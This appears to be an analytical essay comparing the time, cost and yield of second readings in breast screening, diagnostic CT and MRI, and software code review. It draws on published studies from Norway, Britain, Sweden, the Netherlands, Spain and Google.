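Norway screened about 247,000 women in 2024, so reading took 6.5 person-years, consensus 2.9 and assessment 6.2. The breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions in total, so reading is 9% of their radiologists' work and screening as a whole is 22%. The rest includes examining women who have symptoms. The share for reading varied from 5% at one centre to 21% at another. Some positions were vacant, so the true shares are probably a little higher. However, using the measured 41 seconds instead of a minute would cut reading to about 4.5 person-years, or 6% of the work.

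### Why recalls matter more than reading

If AI took over one of the two readings, Norway would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of its breast radiologists' work. Extra recalls could easily cancel that saving. Dropping one reading saves 1 minute per woman, but an assessment takes 60 minutes, so the saving disappears if one more woman in every 60 is recalled, raising the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculated that a rise to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of assessment, more than the 3.3 saved.

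Rounding reading times up favours dropping a reader, because it makes the dropped reading look longer. With the measured time of 41 seconds, a recall rate of about 4.3% would cancel the saving. The hour allowed for assessment has the opposite effect if radiologists spend less time than that on each recalled woman, because the recall rate could then rise further before the saving disappeared.

More consensus meetings would also reduce the saving from dropping a reader. If the share of cases discussed rose from 7.2% to 10% and recalls stayed the same, the extra meetings would take 1.2 person-years, over a third of that saving. Cutting the recall rate to 2.0% would save about 2.4 person-years, even if two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI trials that Hovda and colleagues cite suggest that recalls stay level or rise modestly, so neither a large rise nor a fall to 2.0% looks likely.

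### Minutes multiplied by staff cost

The simplest way to price a reading is to multiply the time it takes by the cost of the reader's time. Guerriero and colleagues did this with data from CADET II, a British trial of an older kind of detection software. A reading took 58.5 seconds on average and a reader's time cost £71.35 an hour. From this they calculated a cost of £1.17 per reading, or £2.35 for two, in 2007/08 prices.

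The £71.35 is an average for a mixed workforce, in which radiologists read 53% of mammograms and less expensive staff read the rest. The study's results for different staffing imply that one reading costs about £1.72 when a radiologist does it and 55p when one of the other staff does. The cheaper reading seems no worse. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms*, compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers in the English programme. The radiologists found 7.84 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the radiographers 7.53, a difference that could be due to chance. Recall rates were also close, at 5.0% and 5.2%.

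Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, used the same method with costs from Linköping University Hospital. A radiologist there costs €79 an hour and reads 29 women's mammograms in that time, so one reading costs €2.7. Each reading takes just over 2 minutes, three times the Norwegian mean. The Swedish pace is an average for all the readers in one region and may include pauses and the time between cases, which the Norwegian logs leave out. Lyth and colleagues did not count the readers' clinical work, administration or training of junior doctors.

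In the Swedish model, a consensus conference cost €5.4 and a recall €371. About 3% of women were recalled at each screening, so recalls cost roughly €11 per woman screened, twice the cost of her two readings. The ratio is similar in the British figures, where a recall rate of 3.4% and an assessment cost of £153 come to about £5.20 per woman screened, against £2.35 for reading.

Lyth and colleagues used these prices to compare standard double reading with a system in which AI scores every mammogram and a second radiologist reads only the riskiest 30%. They simulated 1,000 women from age 40. The AI system needed 11,810 fewer human readings, which saved €20,703, but the AI licence cost €20,840.

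The AI system was still €59,320 cheaper overall because it found more cancers early, when treatment costs less. The women also gained a total of 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. These results assume that every extra cancer the AI system found would otherwise have been diagnosed between screenings. If some of them would never have caused symptoms, finding them would add treatment costs without improving anyone's health.

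### The £25 reading

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put the cost of a reading in the UK programme at £25.11. They started from average salaries of £113,962 for radiologists and £45,600 for radiographers, and adjusted these for role, region, experience and the use of locums (temporary staff). They then weighted the result for the actual mix of staff, their workload and arbitration.

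The model follows women invited to screening from age 50 and uses accuracy results from a Swedish trial. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman invited, over her lifetime, and replacing both saved £160. Keeping both readers and adding AI cost an extra £73. That option also had the largest health gain, but it was only 0.00023 quality-adjusted life years per woman, or about two hours of full health.

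AI alone was the most cost-effective option in the model. It also led to slightly fewer cancer deaths than current practice (1,535 per 100,000 women, compared with 1,545), although its health effect was uncertain and could have been harmful. EEPRU, a health economics research unit, has a plain-language summary of what appears to be the same project on its *Theme 4* page, but it describes AI alone as leading to more deaths and worse outcomes, and therefore unacceptable in practice. In the published model, AI alone led to more deaths than the other two AI options, which may be the comparison EEPRU meant.

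These savings depend heavily on the price of a human reading. Two readings at £25.11 each cost £50.22, while AI costs £5.91 per mammogram, including the licence, computing and staff oversight. Replacing both readers therefore saves about £44 each time a woman attends. Hill and Roadevin tested the effect of doubling the AI's cost, but a cheaper human reading would reduce the saving more. At £5 a reading, the saving would fall to about £4.

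### Other British prices

At 2023 exchange rates, €2.7 is about £2.35, so the price in Hill and Roadevin's model is more than ten times the Swedish one. Other researchers have priced British readings far lower, so the difference between the countries doesn't explain the gap.

Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo used a cost of £5.90 per reading in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (2023). They also give an hourly cost of £110 and a pace of 27 scans an hour, which works out at £4.07 a scan. They say the £5.90 includes overheads and training, which might explain the difference if the £110 leaves some of those costs out. Wild, Yi and colleagues put the cost of a reading in England at £4.83 in *Cost-effectiveness and pricing of AI technology for reading mammograms* (November 2026), a conference abstract from a consultancy.

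| Costing | Staff cost per hour | Readings per hour | Price of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerriero and colleagues, UK, 2007/08 prices | £71.35 | 62 | £1.17 |
| Lyth and colleagues, Sweden | €79 | 29 | €2.7 (£2.35) |
| Lyth and colleagues, outsourced reading | not stated | not stated | €4.8 (£4.20) |
| Wild and colleagues, England | not stated | not stated | £4.83 |
| Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, UK | £110 | 27 | £5.90 |
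| Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, with locums | not stated | not stated | £10.30 |
| Hill and Roadevin, UK | not stated | not stated | £25.11 |

The outsourced Swedish price of €4.8 per reading is a useful check on the other figures. The fee has to cover the company's overheads and its readers' pay and idle time, and presumably a profit, so the full cost of a reading is unlikely to be many times higher, at least in Sweden.

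A Norwegian model also fits better with a low price per reading. In *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025), AI cut the number of human readings by 30% to 50% but was unlikely to be cost-effective at a running cost of €3 per examination. At €1, total costs were about the same with and without AI. If each reading had cost £25, the savings from fewer readings would easily have covered the €3 running cost.

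The estimated saving from replacing one reader with AI varies widely across the three recent British models. It is £4.89 per woman in Vargas-Palacios and colleagues' model, £8.19 in Wild and colleagues' and £31 in Hill and Roadevin's. The price of a reading probably explains only part of this variation, because the models also differ in other ways, including the assumed accuracy of the AI.

### Pricing the Norwegian time at British pay

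A radiologist who earns £113,962 and works 180 seven-hour days a year, the working year that Hovda and colleagues assumed, costs £90 an hour before employer charges. At that rate, a reading that takes 41 seconds, the Norwegian mean, costs £1.03. If the radiologist works 226 days a year, the same reading costs 82p. At £90 an hour, the £25.11 in Hill and Roadevin's model would pay for nearly 17 minutes of the radiologist's time, enough for 24 readings at the Norwegian pace.

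Several ordinary costs could fill part of the gap. The table adds them one after another, choosing generous values each time.

| What the price includes | Price of one reading |
|---|---|
| 41 seconds of a radiologist's pay | £1.03 |
| The slower Swedish pace of 29 an hour | £3.12 |
| Pay doubled for employer charges and overhead | £6.24 |
| Arbitration | £9.05 |
| Locums | £13.45 |

The slower pace makes the biggest proportional difference. It allows for pauses, looking up earlier images and anything else outside the timed reading. Doubling the pay follows the US health department's rule of thumb, but probably overstates the cost here because the rule covers some paid time off that the 180-day year already excludes.

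Arbitration adds 45%, since consensus meetings in Norway took 2.9 person-years for every 6.5 spent on reading. This is a high estimate because Hovda and colleagues rounded the length of a discussion well up. In the Swedish costing, arbitration adds only about 4%.

Locums could add substantially to the cost of a reading in Britain. EEPRU reports that 95% of UK radiology departments used outsourcing in 2024 and 97% used insourcing, at a total cost of £325 million. These figures cover all of radiology, so the cost for breast screening alone is uncertain.

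The £4.40 for locums in the table comes from Vargas-Palacios and colleagues. They took an annual locum bill of £88 million for the whole NHS, assumed that a fifth of it went on breast services, and divided that fifth by 4 million readings (2 million screening examinations, each read twice). The result is an average across all readings, but their model adds it only to the 10% or 20% that locums do. If a fifth of the bill paid for so few readings, each would cost far more than £10.30.

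Even with these additions, the price is only £13.45, a little over half of £25.11. The calculation assumes that every reader is a radiologist, so using the real mix of staff would lower the price.

### Charging the whole job to reading

A price of £25 is easier to reach by dividing a reader's whole salary by the number of mammograms they read. In *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, the median radiologist read 16,519 cases in three years, or about 5,500 a year. At a salary of £113,962, that is nearly £21 a reading. With the study's mix of radiologists and radiographers, the average is about £16, before employer charges, locums or arbitration. Adding those costs could plausibly bring it to £25.

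But reading is a small part of most readers' jobs. A reader who does 5,500 readings a year would spend 63 hours on them at the Norwegian mean, or about nine working days. The same readings would take 105 hours at the mean of 69 seconds in English time logs, where the median was 36 seconds. Either way, reading takes no more than a tenth of a 1,260-hour working year.

Some of that other work is necessary for screening. According to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme*, readers must take part in a quality assurance scheme, attend update training and team meetings, and help with arbitration or consensus. The cost of a reading should include a fair share of this time, but not the time spent examining women who come to hospital with symptoms.

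Dividing a whole salary by the number of readings also makes the cost depend heavily on how much each person reads. *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* gives a minimum of 5,000 readings a year, at which a radiologist's salary works out at £23 a reading. The same salary works out at £57 a reading for someone who reads 2,000 and £11 for someone who reads 10,000, even if both spend the same time on each mammogram. In the English records, 42% of readers fell below the minimum.

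Norway's figures show how much this way of counting can overstate the cost. The programme's radiologists did about 494,000 readings in 2024. At £25.11 each, these would cost £12.4 million, enough to pay 109 radiologists at the UK salary. Norway's breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions for all their work, and the readings take up at most 6.5 of them.

The British total fits within the screening programme's spending. The programme carried out 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24, and reading each one twice at £25.11 per reading would cost £98 million, about half of the £199 million it spent in 2024–25. Adding Hill and Roadevin's £41 for taking each mammogram would leave about £21 million for invitations and assessments, which is possible. But £98 million would pay 859 radiologists for a year. The English programme had 863 readers between 2014 and 2017, and many of them were radiographers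 on less than half a radiologist's salary.

### What remains unexplained

Hill and Roadevin's article doesn't give the reading time behind the £25.11 or the share of a salary they charged to reading, and it refers readers to an appendix for its technical methods. The £41 for a mammogram already includes the cost of one reading, and the model charges for two more in standard practice, so some of the reading may be counted twice unless they made a deduction elsewhere.

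One calculation comes very close to their figure. The article cites Chen and colleagues for its reader costs. The 401 readers in that study double-read 1,404,395 mammograms in a year. Paying each of them a full salary at Hill and Roadevin's rates would cost £33.6 million, or £23.92 per mammogram. Adding 5%, perhaps for arbitration, would bring the cost per mammogram to £25.12.

This could easily be a coincidence, and the article does not show such a calculation. But if the figure was calculated this way, it would cover both readings, because two people read each mammogram. Counting it once per reader would then double the true cost, even with everything else the readers do included in that cost.

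The lower prices are more useful for deciding whether to drop one reading. A hospital that drops a reading frees a minute or two of someone's time, but its salary bill stays the same unless it can cut a session, leave a post empty or hire fewer locums. It would save £25 per reading only if the rest of the reader's job were cut too. If it buys readings from an outside company, it saves the company's fee. Where radiologists are scarce, the freed minutes may be worth more than their pay, because they can spend them on women with symptoms.

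## What a second reading of a medical image finds

A programme that drops the second reading also misses the cancers that only the second reader would have found. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) counted these cancers in the southern Netherlands in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Thirteen radiologists read mammograms from 99,013 women. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and neither saw the other's verdict. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted to, without arbitration.

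The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. They therefore did about 1,200 readings and made 6.5 false recalls for each additional cancer found. The first readers did only about 160 readings and made 3.8 false recalls per cancer, but they had the obvious cancers to find, and the second readers were credited only with cancers the first had missed.

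The added cancers also tended to be less aggressive. Of the 61 invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found. The other 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. Finding such a cancer early may spare a woman harsher treatment later. It may also be overdiagnosis, meaning that she is treated for something that would never have harmed her, and a count of added cancers does not distinguish the two.

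The Dutch programme had another, highly selective check. The technicians who took the images noted which women they would recall, and a supervising radiologist reviewed the women on that list whom both readers had passed. The supervisor recalled 22 of them, and six had cancer. That is 27% of the recalls, compared with 13% of the recalls added by second readers, though six is a small number.

### The price of an added cancer

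The second readings needed to find one additional cancer in the Netherlands cost about €3,300 at the Swedish price of €2.7 per reading from Lyth and colleagues, or about £30,300 at the £25.11 per reading in Hill and Roadevin's model. They take one radiologist about 14 hours at the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds per reading.

The Dutch programme's own accounts fit the lower price much better. According to Coolen and her co-authors, a screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that went to the screening radiologists, or at most €3.30 for each of the two readings.

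Each extra cancer found came with about 7.5 recalls, including that of the woman who had it. At the Swedish price of €371 per recall, follow-up adds €2,800, for a total of about €6,000. Hill and Roadevin's British tariffs are £68 for an ultrasound and roughly £390 for a biopsy. If every recalled woman had an ultrasound and 31% had a biopsy, as in the Dutch study, follow-up would add about £1,400, for a total of nearly £32,000. Follow-up almost doubles the cost at the low price per reading but hardly changes it at the high one. Neither total includes cancer treatment or the worry of the healthy women recalled.

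### A smaller gain in Spain

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) reports a much less favourable result from a programme in Barcelona. Double reading of 28,636 women's mammograms found 148 cancers, while the first reader alone would have found 137. Finding the extra 11 cost €183,523, or €16,684 each. About €132,300 of that went on staff and €50,600 on follow-up tests.

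The staff cost of the second reading and any consensus or arbitration works out at €4.60 per woman, a little above the Swedish price. Barcelona differed more from the Netherlands in what the readings found, needing 2,600 second readings per added cancer, more than twice the Dutch number. Barcelona had fewer cancers to find (5.2 per 1,000 women, against 7.0 in the Netherlands), and the first reader had already found 93% of them, against 88%. First readers in Barcelona also recalled more women (4.6%, against 3.0%), which may have left fewer cancers for the second reader to find.

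Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective, partly because each additional cancer it found cost €16,684, twice the average cost of a cancer found by single reading. But an additional cancer will nearly always cost more than the average one, since the first reader has already found the easy cases. Whether the second reading is worth the money depends on how much the woman gains from earlier treatment, which the study did not measure.

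They also found no statistically significant difference in the detection rate. Their reported p-value matches a test that assumes each reading strategy was used on different women, although all the strategies were used on the same mammograms. Coolen's team used a test for paired data, which is better at detecting a small but consistent gain. The small number of added cancers is a more serious problem, because five more would have lowered the cost to about €11,500 per added cancer, and five fewer would have raised it to about €30,600.

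Posso's team later pooled four studies covering 77,507 mammograms, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms* reports. Double reading found 6.01 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 5.65 for single reading, and produced 47.0 false positives per 1,000, compared with 40.6. Neither difference was statistically significant. If these estimates are right, finding one more cancer takes about 2,800 second readings and produces about 18 more false positives. The researchers warned that the studies were few and dissimilar, and that single reading may have performed better than it would elsewhere because the radiologists were highly trained.

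### What arbitration changes

The largest of these comparisons, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018), analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 English screening centres. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged, as the Dutch programme did, would have raised this to 6.19%. Arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the first readers' rate, because arbitrators overruled many false alarms from both first and second readers. Of the 7,055 cancers, 627 were flagged only by the second reader.

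| Study | Second readings per added cancer | False recalls per added cancer | Readings at €2.7 | Readings at £25.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen and colleagues, Netherlands | 1,210 | 6.5 more | €3,300 | £30,300 |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, England | 1,280 | about 10 fewer | €3,500 | £32,200 |
| Posso and colleagues, Spain | 2,600 | 3 more | €7,000 | £65,400 |
| Pooled studies, from AuntMinnieEurope | 2,780 | 18 more | €7,500 | £69,800 |

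The Spanish row leaves out 119 extra women whom double reading sent for an early repeat mammogram after 12 months.

The English second readers found cancers at almost the Dutch rate, but fewer healthy women were called back. At Swedish prices, a second reading for 1,000 English women would cost €2,700, and arbitration about €190. Avoiding 6.7 recalls would save €2,500, so the net cost would be about €390 per 1,000 women, or €500 per added cancer. If a reading cost £25.11, the savings from avoided recalls would cover less than a tenth of that cost.

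Arbitration doesn't guarantee this result. Barcelona also used consensus and arbitration, but its recall rate still rose from 4.6% to 4.8%. In one study that ECIBC collected, double reading doubled the odds of a false positive. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes research led by Nuala Healy in which consensus review cut recalls without affecting cancer detection. The effect depends largely on how often arbitrators decide against recall. In England, they recalled roughly a quarter of the women on whom the readers disagreed, judging by figures in Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*.

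Arbitrators can also overrule a reader who was right. Quinn and colleagues followed 401,682 women from the same English trial until their next screening. Among the women who turned out to have cancer, 3,931 had at least one reader who wanted to recall them, but the programme found only 3,539 cancers at the time. So at least 392 women were diagnosed later even though a reader had flagged them. Some of them may have been recalled for tests that found nothing, and some of the cancers may have been new. Others presumably had visible cancers that arbitrators dismissed.

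The effect of hiding the first reader's decision also depends on arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women to compare English centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where the software hid it. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, seeing the decision made no difference.

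Second readers thus seem to copy some of the first reader's recalls, and in most centres a copied recall skips arbitration because the two readers agree. Where the first reader's decision was hidden, the final recall rate was 3.96%, compared with 4.16% where it was visible, and a slightly larger share of recalled women had cancer. Part of this difference may have another cause, because first readers, who have no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions.

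In a programme that recalls everyone either reader flags, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second raises recalls instead of lowering them. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison in which it raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and the share of cancers found from 76% to 83%. Readers who work separately flag more women between them, and without arbitration the programme recalls all of those women.

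### Two readers often miss the same cancer

The English readers agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screening and 97.2% at later ones, when they had earlier images for comparison. Most of these were easy cases, because most women have nothing suspicious on their mammograms. When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, the other agreed less than half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which like Fleiss' kappa allows for chance agreement, was 0.62 for both first and later screenings, although readers disagreed more than twice as often at first screenings. Quinn and colleagues advise against using it for screening because its value depends heavily on how common recalls are. Their warning also applies to comparisons like the one between moderation rules above, since scams and hate speech are not equally common.

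The yield of a second reading depends most on how often the two readers agree about women who have cancer. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%, so out of every 100 cancers the second reader catches 16 that the first missed. Suppose instead that 10% of cancers are invisible to every reader and each reader misses a random 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall, but both miss about 11%, so the second reader catches only 9.

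The English data look more like the second case. Of 1,279 women diagnosed with cancer at a first screening or by the next one, the first reader passed 541 and the second passed 512. If their misses had been independent, both readers would have passed about 217 of these women, but both passed 461. Second readers flagged 60% of all the women with cancer but only 15% of those the first reader had passed, a quarter of the rate expected under independence.

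These figures overstate how often both readers miss the same visible cancer, because they include cancers diagnosed up to the next screening, many of which were not yet visible. But the readers are still likely to miss some of the same visible cancers, since they look at the same images, and dense tissue or a faint shadow makes a cancer harder for both to see.

Readers also influence each other. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. The records did not show who had looked. Pairs who agreed more did not find detectably more or fewer cancers, but many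 pairs had read too few mammograms for a difference to show up. Pairs who disagreed more sent more cases to arbitration, which raised costs.

Expecting a second reading may also change how the first reader works. All these studies estimate the results of single reading from the decisions of first readers who knew that a colleague would check them. Coolen's team could not be sure that radiologists would read the same way without a second reader, and Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, quotes a similar warning from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. A lone reader might look longer, or recall more women to be safe, and either would change the saving from dropping the second reader.

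### CT and MRI

Outside screening, the patient is usually ill or injured, and a report may describe a dozen findings instead of giving one verdict. Second readers therefore disagree with the report more often than in screening. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies of this, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) summarises others.

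| Scans | Source | Second reader disagreed | Care changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis after injury | Geijer and Geijer | 30% | 2.3% |
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis in cancer patients | Geijer and Geijer | 17% (major only) | 3% |
| CT or ultrasound for pancreatic, liver or bile duct cancer | Geijer and Geijer | 8–12% (major only) | 9% |
| CT in cancer patients | Brady | 31–37% | up to 23% |

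In the injury scans, about one in 13 disagreements changed the patient's care. The second reading mattered more for cancer patients, because their treatment depends on how far the tumour has spread. Specialists who reread 1,081 emergency head CTs found only four clinically significant errors (0.4%).

MRI shows the same wide range. In *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*, specialists disagreed with 58 of 153 reports on women with cancer of the womb lining, mostly about the number or location of lesions. Brady notes that neuroradiologists who reread brain and spine scans reported by general radiologists had major disagreements with 13% of the reports and minor ones with 21%.

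A disagreement doesn't prove that the first reader was wrong. Brady describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. But in two studies that Geijer and Geijer include, the specialist's reading was the more accurate one in 84% and 90% of the cases where doctors later established the diagnosis. This supports sending scans to a specialist in the first place, but it doesn't show how much a second reader of equal skill would add.

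One study of bowel CT scans can be compared directly with mammography. Single reading of 186 scans found 11 cancers and produced 5 false positives, while double reading found 12 cancers and produced 10 false positives. Finding one more cancer therefore took 186 second readings and led to 5 more false positives. One additional cancer is far too few for a reliable rate, but it makes sense that fewer readings are needed to find each one where cancer is more common.

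The cost depends on the time per case, but these studies include little information about it. A CT examination can contain hundreds of images, so the estimates here use 10 minutes per second reading. For the injury scans, changing one patient's care would take 43 readings, or about 7 hours, and cost about €570 at the Swedish rate of €79 an hour. For the emergency head scans, finding one significant error would take 45 hours and cost about €3,600. If each reading took 20 minutes, both costs would double.

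The sixfold gap between these two kinds of scan would remain at any reading time, as long as both take equally long to read. Geijer and Geijer suggest using systematic double reading only for selected high-risk examinations, which fits this arithmetic. Letting radiologists choose which of their own cases get a second reading may work similarly. In two Norwegian studies of this approach, the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of abdominal CT reports and 9% of chest reports, though the radiologists had probably picked their harder cases.

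### When false alarms cost more than wages

Employing cheaper readers saves little if they raise more false alarms. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* (Torres-Mejía, Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 Mexican radiographers on 110 mammograms after six months of training. The median radiographer found 73% of the cancers, about the same share as the radiologists in the cost model, but flagged 49.5% of the women without cancer.

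In the model, a month of reading cost $44,165 in total when done by a radiographer, who was paid $407, and $17,019 when done by a radiologist, who was paid $663. Nearly all of the difference came from follow-up tests. False positives were 47% of all mammograms for the radiographer and 16% for the radiologist, or 29 more false positives at 93 mammograms a month. At about $800 each, these cost some $23,500, over 90 times the $256 saved in pay. (The published gap is larger because the model also included busier months.) At that price, one extra false positive every three months would cancel the saving.

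The comparison is seriously flawed because the two groups read different mixes of cases, as Torres-Mejía and colleagues acknowledge. The radiographers' false alarm rate came from a deliberately difficult test set, while the radiologists' came from an earlier study in a clinical setting. American radiologists who had read the test mammograms in their ordinary work had recalled 39% of the women without cancer, so the harder cases probably explain much of the gap between the two groups.

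Torres-Mejía and colleagues estimated that radiologists tested on the same mammograms would cost $19,061 a month, still far less than the radiographers. That figure looks too low. They assumed that the radiologists would wrongly flag 46% of healthy women, nearly as many as the radiographers did, so under their model the monthly cost should be nearly as high.

Better-trained radiographers don't seem to have this problem. In England, Chen and colleagues found almost equal recall rates for radiographers and radiologists. Radiographers who read mammograms there take a master's-level course and practise on 1,500 to 2,000 cases with feedback, whereas the median Mexican trainee had read 777. The Mexican model also included a scenario in which a radiographer read every mammogram first and passed the uncertain ones to a radiologist. This lowered the monthly cost to $16,331, slightly less than using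 a radiologist alone, but the difference was well within the model's margin of error.

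## Code review: time, cost per change and defects found

Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, who gives a verdict, an engineer reviewing code usually starts a discussion with the person who wrote it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google. An engineer edits code, compares the old and new versions, and reads any warnings from automatic checks. The engineer then sends the change to one or more colleagues, who read it on a web page and attach comments to particular lines. The engineer edits the code or replies, uploads a new version, and the reviewers look again. Once the engineer has dealt with every comment, a reviewer approves the change and the engineer merges it into the shared code. Other organisations follow similar steps, though GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request and Meta calls it a diff.

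Today's process replaced the formal code inspection, which Fagan set out in 1976. An inspection had six stages: planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. In the meeting, the author and the reviewers sat in one room and went through the code together to find defects. A two-hour meeting of four people takes eight hours of staff time, so if they find eight defects, that is an hour per defect, excluding preparation. Researchers broadly agreed that inspections worked, but most companies found them too slow and cumbersome.

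Hours per defect was a fair measure of inspectors' work because they met only to find defects. It suits modern review less well. An early Google employee introduced code review there mainly to make engineers write code that others could understand, and regarded finding bugs as a bonus.

### Hours and changes at Google

Sadowski and her co-authors analysed about 9 million changes that Google engineers made between January 2014 and July 2016. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 engineers about a change each had recently sent for review.

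The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week, and 80% of reviewers handled fewer than 10. The median change altered 24 lines, and more than a tenth altered a single line. The median number of reviewers was one, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. Over 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

The researchers measured reviewing time from five weeks of tool logs from October 2016, using the 10-minute session rule that Jaspan and colleagues describe. Developers spent a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing (8% of a 40-hour week) and a median of 2.6 hours.

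Dividing the median of 2.6 hours by the median of 4 changes gives 39 minutes per change. This figure is rough because the developer with the median hours may not be the one with the median number of changes.

Google's company-wide totals lead to a similar estimate. Google had about 25,000 developers, so at 3.2 hours each they spent 80,000 hours a week on review. They made about 20,000 changes each workday, or 100,000 a week, which works out at 48 minutes per change. This figure could be somewhat high because the 3.2-hour average covers only people with data for all five weeks, who may review more than people with data for only some weeks. The average also includes time spent looking at changes without approving them.

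### Most reviews take a few minutes

A later Google study appears to contradict both figures. In *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) measured review time to determine which reviews were unusually long, as a way to identify those that had turned into conflicts. For each change, they added up the time all reviewers spent reading it, commenting on it or looking up related documentation. The median was 4 minutes. A tenth of reviews took 14 seconds or less, and a tenth took 48 minutes or more.

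The two studies are consistent if a small number of long reviews account for most of the review time. The mean would be 6.5 minutes if every review in the top tenth took exactly 48 minutes and all the others were as short as the percentiles allow. The true mean must be higher, since many reviews took longer than these minimums.

A better estimate of the mean requires an assumption about how review times are distributed. Task times often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The mean is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms. With a median of 4 minutes, the 90th percentile of 48 minutes gives σ = 1.94 and a mean of 26 minutes, while the 10th percentile of 14 seconds gives σ = 2.22 and a mean of 47 minutes. The earlier figures of 39 and 48 minutes are therefore plausible as means, even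 though the median review takes 4 minutes.

On the lower of these two estimates, the longest tenth of reviews takes about three-quarters of all reviewing time, and the shortest half takes about 3%. Some of the long reviews probably involve difficult code. Others are long because the reviewer is teaching a new colleague or arguing with the author, and a company might want more teaching and less arguing.

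### The cost of one change

The costs here assume that an engineer earns $65 an hour. Doubling this for employer charges and overhead, as before, gives a loaded wage of $130 an hour, or about $2.17 a minute. Many engineers at large technology companies earn more, so their reviews cost proportionally more.

| Reviewer time per change | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile, from Egelman and colleagues | 0.23 | $0.51 |
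| Median, from Egelman and colleagues | 4 | $8.67 |
| Mean, lower lognormal estimate | 26 | $57 |
| Median hours divided by median changes, from Sadowski and colleagues | 39 | $85 |
| Total hours divided by total changes, from Sadowski and colleagues | 48 | $104 |

A typical review therefore costs about $9, but the mean is probably between $57 and $104, so a company that budgeted $9 per change would spend far more than it planned. Reviewing an average code change costs as much as roughly 100 moderation decisions, which cost about 77 cents each at American wages.

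Even the top of that range could be too low, because the 2016 logs missed some of the work. If they left out the same 2 hours per engineer per week that Google's more detailed logging later recorded, the mean would rise from 3.2 hours to 5.2, and the time per change would rise from 48 minutes to 78, at a cost of $169.

Authors also spend time on a review. Egelman and colleagues measured how long authors worked on a change between requesting a review and merging it, including time spent editing code to satisfy the reviewer. The median was 13 minutes, or $28, more than three times the reviewers' median. A tenth of changes took their authors at least 112 minutes, or $243.

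The cost of checking should include the time an author spends answering false alarms, such as mistaken objections, but not the time spent fixing real bugs, because the change needed those fixes anyway. The logs don't separate the two. In the Google survey, 8 of the 44 engineers described the comments they received as unhelpful. If a similar share of authors' time went on unhelpful comments, false alarms would add about $5 to the cost of a change with the median author time. This is a guess, because an unhelpful comment may take no time to dismiss or may start a long argument.

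### Other companies and newer surveys

Most other estimates of reviewing time are higher than Google's. Sadowski and colleagues cite a self-reported average of 6.4 hours a week among open-source developers. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports 5.2 to 10 hours per developer per week, based on one company's project-tracking data. Of the engineers surveyed for *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), who write software for scientific research, 84% said they spent up to 5 hours a week on review.

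The largest recent survey is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2026, 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company responded to it. The median respondent reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week.

| Group | Hours of review a week | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 3.2 (mean), 2.6 (median) | Tool logs |
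| Open-source developers | 6.4 | Self-report |
| One company, 2021 | 5.2–10 | Project tracker |
| Research software engineers, 2025 | Up to 5 for 84% | Self-report |
| Large software company, 2026 | 6–10 (median) | Self-report |

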